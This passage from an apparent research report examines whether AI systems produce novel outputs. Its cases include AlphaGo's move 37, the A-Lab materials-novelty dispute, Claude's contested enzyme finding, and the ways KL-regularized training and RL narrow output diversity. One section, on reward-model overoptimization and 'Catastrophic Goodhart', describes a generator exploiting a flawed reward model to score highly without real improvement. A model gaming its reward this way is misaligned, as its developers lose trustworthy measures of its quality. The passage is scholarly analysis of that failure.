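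One of the three was a question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction, at 0.22002 × 2ⁿ, was consistent with this. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be below any given fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. A referee who trusted Erdős's judgment would have had good reason to expect a mistake, but the kernel checked only the proof.

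These problems are so closely studied that probably no one had already solved them. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution can turn out to be a small change to known methods, and that experts may need a long time to recognize this.

A result that is new to the world can still be easy for a model to reproduce. Astra resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, and the six disproofs appear to contain three different arguments. The model seems to find this result reliably with enough time and feedback from Lean, so it may not be a novel output by this report's definition, although no mathematician had found it before. Problem 548, which Astra solved in one of three attempts, is a better candidate for a novel output.

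The fixed budget also makes failures visible. However, a failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacked a correct argument, because the budget may have run out while the model was formalizing one. The results are also changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

### Move 37

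The final result of a board game is an oracle, but players have to choose their moves before that result is known. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a learned evaluator to help choose its moves.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players were conventionally advised against this because it gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-host Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said it was not a human move and came to find it beautiful. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that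 a human would play it. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. He resigned the game after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the design. A policy network, the generator in this report's terms, learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It assigned move 37 a very low probability. A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. It was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Each position was labeled with the winner of its game, without anyone rating the moves.

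During play, the program simulates continuations. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Q(a) is the average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each simulation's result is half the value network's estimate and half the outcome of a quick game that the program plays to the end with simple moves. When the time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

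The search therefore starts with the generator's prior and gradually relies on it less. Suppose c is 5, the favorite move has a probability of 0.5 and an average result of 0.1, and untried moves start at 0. If we ignore all other moves, an untried move with a probability of 1% is first tried after about 66 simulations, and one with a probability of one in 10,000 after about 50,000. After that, good results can make it the most visited move. The prior only delayed this move, whereas top-p sampling would have discarded it permanently. With much less computing time, AlphaGo would probably never have considered it.

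### Learning from results instead of preferences

Move 37 is evidence that a learned evaluator can sometimes be trusted with unfamiliar outputs, despite the failures of reward models. AlphaGo's value network was a learned approximation, as a reward model is, but its labels came from game results, which give a strange move credit whenever it leads to wins. A network trained on people's comparisons of moves would probably have scored the fifth-line move low, since even professionals were puzzled by it.

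A network trained on millions of game results, together with a deep search, rated AlphaGo's move 37 above the alternatives. This is better evidence that the move was good than the win itself, which doesn't prove it. A player can win despite a bad move, and AlphaGo won three other games without move 37.

A value network can still inherit something from the games in its training data, because a result depends on how both sides play after the position. If p is the way the program plays in training, the network learns

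$$v(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both sides play according to } p\,\right]$$

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose a strange position is a certain win for a player who finds one unlikely follow-up, and a loss otherwise. If the program finds the follow-up in 5% of its games, the average label is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.9. The network then learns that a winning position is nearly lost. The labels are accurate, but they describe the position in the hands of a player who seldom finds the right move. A penalty on improbable play can thus come in without any human preference. Search can correct it, provided that it looks far enough to find the follow-up.

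The choice of training games also affects how well a value network predicts the results of new games. When Silver and his co-authors trained one on human games, it largely memorized who had won. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on positions from separate self-play games, its errors on training and new positions were almost equal, at about 0.23. But the self-play began with a network that imitated people, so these positions may still have resembled those in human games.

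Lee exposed a weakness of this kind in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo had also put the probability of his move 78 at about one in 10,000, and it answered the move badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network had put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 70% at move 79 and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87.

Leaving out human games only partly helps. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned entirely from self-play, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee, though it also had a better network design. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a later program that also learned from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it would lose to ordinary amateurs.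 It won by steering the game towards large circular groups of stones, whose danger KataGo failed to recognize. Such groups are presumably rare when KataGo plays itself.

Developers can add games that start from the neglected positions and use the rules to label each one correctly with almost no effort. More comparisons from the same raters would only repeat their preferences. Predictors trained on laboratory results have similar blind spots, but each new label requires an experiment.

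## Empirical measurement

A laboratory measurement, like a game result, doesn't depend on how probable the output was under the model that generated it. Suppose a model proposes two recipes for wood glue, an ordinary one and one that contains crushed seashells. Someone mixes both, glues blocks of wood together and pulls until the joints break. The force gauge reads 310 newtons for the ordinary glue and 420 for the seashell glue. These readings depend on the strength of the joints, and neither the model's probability for the word "seashells" nor a chemist's view that the recipe is silly can affect them.

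The same is true of a molecule that binds to a protein or a new way to train neural networks. Once a network is trained the new way, its error rate on fresh data depends on the network and the data. People may still have to judge whether the result is interesting, as they did with the research ideas tested by Si and colleagues.

A reading R can be written as

$$R = s + b + \varepsilon$$

where s is the property of interest, b is an error that repeats every time someone measures the same candidate, and ε is an error that varies at random. If b and ε are unrelated to likelihood among candidates with the same s, so is the reading. A verdict also depends on four choices that people make around the reading:

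| Choice | In the glue test | How a good unusual glue could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidates to measure | A chemist tries 20 of 1,000 recipes | The chemist skips the seashells |
| What quantity to measure | Breaking force after one hour | The glue needs two days to set |
| Over what range to trust the instrument | The gauge stops at 500 newtons | A joint that holds 900 gets the same reading as one that holds 500 |
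| How to interpret the data | Any break counts against the glue | The wood broke first because the glue was stronger |

The gauge works properly in all four cases. The chemist set up the test for ordinary glues, so equally good glues get different verdicts.

### When most hits are false

An assay is a laboratory test for a particular property, such as whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 molecules, 10 of which are active. The assay detects all 10 but also gives a positive result for 1% of the inactive ones, which adds about 100 false positives. It classifies about 99% of the molecules correctly, but only about 9% of its positive results are correct.

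If the false positives are random, repeating the assay on the 110 hits leaves the 10 true ones and about one false one. In general, the share of real hits among molecules that test positive k times in a row is

$$\frac{A\,d^{\,k}}{A\,d^{\,k} + I f^{\,k}}$$

where A and I are the numbers of active and inactive molecules, d is the chance of detecting an active one, and f is the false-positive rate. Here d is 1. If it were 0.8, only about six of the 10 active molecules would pass twice, so a strict demand for repeated success also causes false rejections.

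Repeating a measurement doesn't remove errors that recur in every run. Suppose the assay detects activity as light, and 50 of the 100 false hits are molecules that glow by themselves. They glow again in the second run, so about 60 hits remain, only 10 of them real. A hundred more runs would leave the same 60, because averaging shrinks the random error ε but not the bias b. A second assay that doesn't rely on light, with the same 1% error rate, would probably remove all or nearly all of the glowing molecules. Panels of language-model judges have the same problem when the judges make the same mistakes.

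As with the outputs that evaluator A accepted, a hit is less likely to be real if the proposal was improbable. Instead of discarding improbable hits as likely errors, a laboratory can run the experiment once more to avoid losing the real ones.

### The A-Lab's new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make inorganic powders. The researchers searched the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, for compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and were missing from a standard catalog of known crystals. They removed any that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. They then removed compounds that would react with air, which left 146, and picked 57 whose ingredients were easy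 to get.

For each target material, a model trained on published recipes proposes up to five recipes based on similar known materials. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Neural networks identify the compounds in the powder from this pattern, and another program checks the result by fitting a calculated pattern to the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the lab tries other recipes.

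The paper originally had the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them were new. Of the 36 samples that the paper counted as full successes, they found errors in the analysis of 35:

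| Error | Samples (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns whether a crystal is ordered, with each kind of atom in its own positions, or disordered, with two kinds sharing the same positions at random. The calculations predicted ordered crystals, many of which would have been new. Leeman and his co-authors think that about two thirds of the claimed materials were disordered versions that chemists already knew.

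Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees. The sample's pattern has no such peak. It looks like an ordinary solid solution, in which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form one crystal with the metals mixed at random. The atomic spacing of a solid solution changes roughly in proportion to the mixture, a rule called Vegard's law. With x as the share of nickel and spacings in ångströms,

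$$a(x) = 4.214\,(1-x) + 4.1718\,x$$

The reported spacing of 4.2031 gives x ≈ 0.26, close to the formula's nickel fraction of 0.25.

For some samples, X-ray diffraction couldn't have shown whether the crystal was ordered or disordered. One target was an ordered crystal, with tin and antimony in separate positions. In the disordered version, the two elements are mixed across the same positions. X-rays scatter off electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so the two crystals have almost identical diffraction patterns.

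### Where the A-Lab went wrong

The readings themselves seem to have been sound. Leeman and colleagues based their own analysis on them, although reconstructing them from the published graphs lowered the quality of the data.

The clearest failure was in interpretation. The software accepted poor fits, and the analysis did too little to check whether known compounds could explain the patterns. Diffraction also could not distinguish order from disorder in the tin and antimony sample. The choice of what to measure was too narrow as well, because a claim to a new material normally requires measuring its composition as well as its structure. Composition is hard to measure in a powder that may be almost half other material.

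The choice of candidates made the mistake likely because the Materials Project represents all its compounds as ordered, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could pass as a new one. The lab then calculated each target's expected diffraction pattern from the same database entry. The assumption of order therefore affected both the choice of target and the check on the result, much as a model that misreads a task can repeat the error in both its program and its tests.

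The paper's corrected title replaces "novel" with "inorganic". Szymanski and colleagues now report that the lab made 36 of 57 targets, failed to make 17 and got inconclusive results for four. This 36 is a new count, not the set that Leeman and his co-authors examined. Szymanski's group calls the targets "new to the lab", meaning that the data behind the lab's recipes didn't include them, and acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them. The group also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Its list of further successes still includes Mg₃NiO₄, which researchers made by regrinding and reheating a sample by hand.

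This concedes the main point about novelty. The two groups may still disagree about what some of the powders contain. Szymanski and his co-authors refitted the patterns by hand and report that none of the 36 can be explained satisfactorily without the target. The four inconclusive results are also far fewer than the 18 very poor fits in the critique. Even on the critics' view, the robots made and measured the powders, which is useful even if it isn't a discovery.

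Leeman and colleagues recommend that chemists accept a new material only if known ones can't explain the data equally well. This is a prior against novelty, and it would cause a false rejection if an ordered tin and antimony crystal had formed. It is still reasonable in a densely explored field, as long as chemists respond to a tie by measuring with a different technique instead of concluding that the material is known.

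A similar mistake has since happened with MatterGen, a generative model for crystals. Microsoft used it to propose the compound TaCr₂O₆, and researchers then made the compound in a disordered form. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt reanalyzed the crystal structure and found that the compound wasn't novel. According to the paper's subtitle, MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". A successful synthesis can therefore confirm that a proposal works even when the generator learned it from a training example.

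### Hit rates and controls

Success rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In the same experiments, the A-Lab made 63% of its targets, but only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their intended target. The target rate is more useful to someone who needs the material, and the recipe rate to someone who has to pay for furnace time.

Measuring a crystal's brightness takes much less interpretation than determining its structure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an automated platform that researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University presented in May 2026. It made tiny lead-free crystals in flowing droplets, measured their optical properties and used each result to choose the ingredient ratios, temperature and reaction time for the next attempt. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and, according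 to the university, improved the crystals' brightness. An unusual recipe scores as well as a familiar one if its crystals are equally bright, though a device may also need crystals that last for years.

The best reading from many experiments is partly due to luck. Even if all 120 recipes gave equally bright crystals, the highest reading would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement noise above the average. Measuring a fresh batch of the winning recipe removes this bias. To find out whether the algorithm helped, researchers would also need to compare its results with those from, say, 120 recipes chosen at random from the same range.

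Controls matter for any claimed hit rate. Suppose five of a model's 20 proposed molecules work. If five of 20 random molecules from the same supplier also work, the model did no better than random selection. If only one of the random molecules works, the model looks better, but the evidence is still weak, because splitting the six hits at random between the two groups would give the model at least five about 9% of the time. Each run also needs a molecule known to work and a blank sample, to show that the assay can produce both positive and negative results.

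A good assay doesn't settle the first of the four choices, which candidates to measure. Asharq Al-Awsat discusses an August 2026 essay in *Science* by Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University about the gap between how fast algorithms propose recipes and how fast laboratories can test them. As this gap widens, more proposals will be judged only by whatever process selects the few to test.

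### Who found the enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological finding that began with a very large selection step. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the finding as an early result from the company's new laboratory, reached with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that researchers first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA and that biologists later turned into a gene-editing tool.

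Anthropic's scientists asked Claude, its language model, to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems and then to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. Scientists then synthesized the system in the laboratory and found that the array produces distinct short RNAs.

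That measurement supports the idea that the array is active, but it doesn't show what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the system's function is still unknown and that other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the preprint. Anthropic says early experiments suggest the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is. The phrase "gene-editing tool" in the Financial Express headline goes well beyond this evidence, since detecting RNA doesn't show that the system edits genes.

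The selection also makes it hard to judge how well the agents chose. Fewer than one enzyme in 10,000 led to a place on the final list, and a language model made the choice. We can't calculate a hit rate from one success without the laboratory results for the other 19 candidates, and finding out what the agents missed would require testing some of the systems they rejected.

The finding's novelty is also disputed. The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognize the array and an additional protein as parts of a larger system. A Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

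Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarizes a New York Times report, relays his claims that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experimental data that Claude is supposed to have found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports his view that the new finding matches his team's work.

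Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

The short RNAs would exist no matter who proposed looking for them, so further experiments on the system cannot settle this dispute. Dated drafts could show that the Copenhagen group was first, and records of the training data could show whether Claude had learned of its work. Both accounts may be largely true. Two groups that search the same data for odd enzymes can find the same one, and a literature search would not have turned up Mestre's unpublished work. But if the drafts did reach the training data, the output may have been fairly probable for Claude, and so not novel by this report's definition.

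### Predictions in place of measurements

Laboratories can't run an assay on every candidate, so researchers often train a model on past measurements and use it to score the rest. Scoring is fast and cheap, but each score is a prediction based on measurements of other candidates.

A Gaussian process, a common model for this purpose, shows what happens to unfamiliar candidates. Take units in which untested candidates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the laboratory has measured one candidate without error and got the reading y. For a new candidate whose similarity to the measured one is k, from 0 to 1,

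$$\text{prediction} = k\,y, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sqrt{1-k^2}$$

Suppose the measured candidate has a value y of 2, and two new candidates would also measure 2. The first is very similar to the measured one, with k at 0.9, and gets a prediction of 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.44. The second is very different, with k at 0.1, and gets a prediction of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.99. The two are equally good, but a laboratory that tests the highest predictions first may never reach the second. This can happen even if nobody dislikes unfamiliar candidates, because the model's predictions fall back toward the average when it has little relevant data.

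The laboratory could instead rank candidates by the prediction plus twice the uncertainty. The familiar candidate would score about 2.7 and the unfamiliar one 2.2. A familiar but mediocre candidate, with a prediction of 0.9 and the same uncertainty of 0.44, would score about 1.8 and now rank below the unfamiliar one. AlphaGo's search formula similarly adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The method depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being high enough for unfamiliar candidates, and many predictors are overconfident about these.

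Results from the A-Lab offer some evidence that learned predictions become less reliable as targets become less similar to known materials. Szymanski and colleagues found that recipes based on the literature were more likely to work when the known materials behind them were highly similar to the target. Literature-based recipes produced 30 of the 36 successful targets. The lab found better recipes for nine targets by learning from its own failed experiments, including six for which the literature-based recipes had yielded none of the target. Targets unlike any known material may also be harder to make, so prediction error may not explain all of the drop in success.

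The networks that read the diffraction patterns are more strictly limited, because they can name only compounds from their training set. The lab creates 100 versions of one trained network by randomly switching off half of certain connections, and uses the share of versions that agree as its confidence. If the powder contains something outside the training set, the versions can all agree on a wrong answer.

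Physical calculations can also replace measurements, but they too can be wrong. When the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt yielded LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations had predicted that LaMnO₃ was highly unstable, at 120 meV per atom above the stable compounds, although chemists have often made it. The A-Lab considered only compounds within 10 meV per atom of stability. If nobody had ever made LaMnO₃, this filter would have rejected it without an experiment.

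## What training and search do with the verdicts

Developers can use an evaluator's verdicts to train the generator, or a search program can use them to decide what to try next. Even with a perfect evaluator, training tends to favor outputs that were already probable. Search can move further from the generator's usual outputs, but only if the verdicts give credit for partial progress.

### The prior survives a fair reward

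For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective from the first section can be written as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Its exact solution, which is also the starting point of DPO, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

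$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels as well:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

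Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 before training. A fair reward model gives them the same score, so the exponential factor in their probability ratio is one and the common answer stays 100 times more probable. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, doesn't change this ratio, because β affects it only when the rewards differ.

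If the raters have a typicality bias α, the reward also contains α log π_ref, and the optimum that Zhang and colleagues derive becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With α equal to β, the exponent is 2, and the ratio grows from 100:1 to 10,000:1. To become as likely as the common answer, the rare answer needs a true-reward advantage of (α + β) log 100. With α and β both at 0.1, that is about 0.92, so unbiased raters would have to prefer the rare answer about 72% of the time. Without the bias, the rare answer would still need an advantage of 0.46.

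Setting α equal to β probably exaggerates the bias. For answers of 100 tokens, the α estimated from helpfulness ratings is only 0.0057 when applied to the total log-likelihood. With β at 0.1, the ratio would then grow only from 100 to about 130, and the penalty would do far more than the raters to keep the rare answer rare. With β at 0.01, the ratio would reach about 1,400.

A low β helps a rare answer that is better than the common one. At a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the rare answer's odds by about 22,000, turning 100 to 1 against it into 220 to 1 in its favor, whether the advantage is real or an error in the reward.

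### Correct answers from a narrow model

A verifier that returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect gives all correct outputs the same reward. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its incorrect outputs removed and the rest scaled up. In his example, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The optimum doubles the probabilities of the correct answers to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before.

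Real networks can only approximate this result, so training has to choose among approximations. Dymetman compares two. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal mix of answers, with a divergence from the base model of 0.44 nats. The second is right 98% of the time but gives one answer a probability of 0.88, and its divergence is 1.22 nats. With β at 0.1, the first model scores higher, 0.886 to 0.858. With β at 0.01, the second scores higher, 0.968 to 0.926, because five points of accuracy now outweigh the loss of variety. Some developers drop the divergence penalty entirely, in which case a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as high as a model that can produce all of them.

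GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of a good but improbable output until the formula gives it the same final probability as a good common one. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the bonus is 0.46 when β is 0.1. They report more variety without lower quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the reward by the outcome's current probability, so a success that is 100 times rarer gets 100 times the reward.

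Both corrections are designed to favor improbable outputs, which may be right for training. But a bad output that the evaluator wrongly accepts also gets the bonus, and rarer outputs get larger bonuses. Such corrections therefore work best with a strict verifier.

### How much variety do models lose?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish the model after every stage of training. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change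 at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Models | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The biggest losses of variety came from imitating examples, before the generator had learned from any verdicts. Think's examples came from only two teacher models. Preference training removed a good deal more variety from the Instruct models, but reinforcement learning on its own left most of it intact. The comparison between Think and Instruct is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.

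Some of the variety a model loses in training is just a variety of mistakes, and losing that does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 38% of the decline in variety remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. For short stories, the effective number of different outputs among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The trained models' stories may well be better, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect a lack of variety across all 16.

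In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

The sharpening formula doesn't explain Elias very well. The name is about 600 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the web fiction that Olmo 3 learned from, whereas we would expect names common in the training text if training only amplified what the base model found likely. Even among the stories used in Olmo 3's later training, only 3.9% contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, which suggests that a small amount of data had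 a large effect. Word counts can't rule out that a base model gives "Elias" a high probability after a bare request for a story.

### Getting the variety back

More fine-tuning can reduce variety or restore it, depending on the examples. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more fine-tuning examples made a model's stories less varied. Larger base models were more varied than small ones, but after instruction training they were mostly less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared models with the people whose answers they were supposed to match. On three surveys, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model were the same 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers were. On programming problems, the models' solutions were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another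 as human solutions were, so some were too varied. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved both the high and the low ratios closer to 1.

The two findings are consistent if a fine-tuned model picks up the variety in its examples. Thousands of survey answers from different people vary much more than a typical set of polished assistant replies.

Springer and colleagues avoid this by separating a text's subject from its wording. During pretraining, notes on topic, genre and characters precede each document, and the model learns to write these notes too. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to respond given the notes, without training it on which notes to write. When the trained model responds to a prompt, it first generates notes and then an answer that fits them. This reduced the loss of diversity by a factor of up to six compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The method has to start in pretraining,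 so developers can't simply add it to a finished model.

Verbalized sampling needs only a prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, and one version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. When asked directly for a US state, one model answered California 95% of the time, but when asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

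In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, plain requests for a list did about as well as verbalized prompts, which also ask for probabilities. This suggests that asking for many answers at once matters more than asking for probabilities. With Llama 8B and up to 1,000 answers, the plain list covered 96.5% of the known answers and one version of the verbalized prompt covered 97.8%. With either prompt, someone still has to judge the longer list.

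### When the reward is wrong

A generator that moves far from its reference model can produce outputs that score well for bad reasons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. This let them compare the smaller models' scores with the large model's "true" score at any point. As optimization went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

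For best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted the true score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/2b. If that were 2, the best n would be about 150, and choosing from more outputs would give worse results. Larger reward models and more preference data allowed more optimization before the decline.

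In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in DPO and related methods, often before training had completed a single pass through the data. The same year, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can't prevent overoptimization if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. By producing the overrated outputs just often enough, a generator can then reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from its starting model and no real improvement. The reward models they tested didn't seem to make such errors. For mathematics and code, many developers have since replaced learned rewards with exact checks.

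Choosing β is therefore difficult when the goal is to get novel outputs by training against a reward model. A high β keeps good rare answers rare. Lowering it makes them more common, but it also makes overrated outputs more common, because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar text.

### An output that never appears is never rewarded

The formula for π* assumes that training takes every possible output into account. In practice, the model learns from the outputs it samples. If a good output has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

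$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10% in 1,000 samples and 63% in 10,000. Training usually takes far fewer samples of each problem at a time, and in a group of 16 the chance is 0.16%.

A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation:

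$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If all 16 outputs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happens on the hardest problems, where the model most needs new ideas. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. If only one of the 16 outputs succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each success when half succeed.

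It gives no such push to an unusual solution to an easy problem. If 15 outputs solve the problem in the ordinary way and one in a new way, all 16 rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. The verifier correctly accepts the new solution, but the model doesn't learn to use it more often.

Training can raise the probability of an output the model has never sampled. All outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one problem can make an unseen solution to another more likely. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of 0.03%. If easier problems teach the model to get each step right 80% of the time, that probability rises to 33%, even though training never rewarded that solution.

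### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Their usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it might solve A 90% of the time but B only once in 10,000 attempts. Its average pass@1 would rise from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to about 51%, because it would rarely solve B even in 256 attempts.

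*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions also had low perplexity under the base models, so they were mostly solutions the base models would have written anyway.

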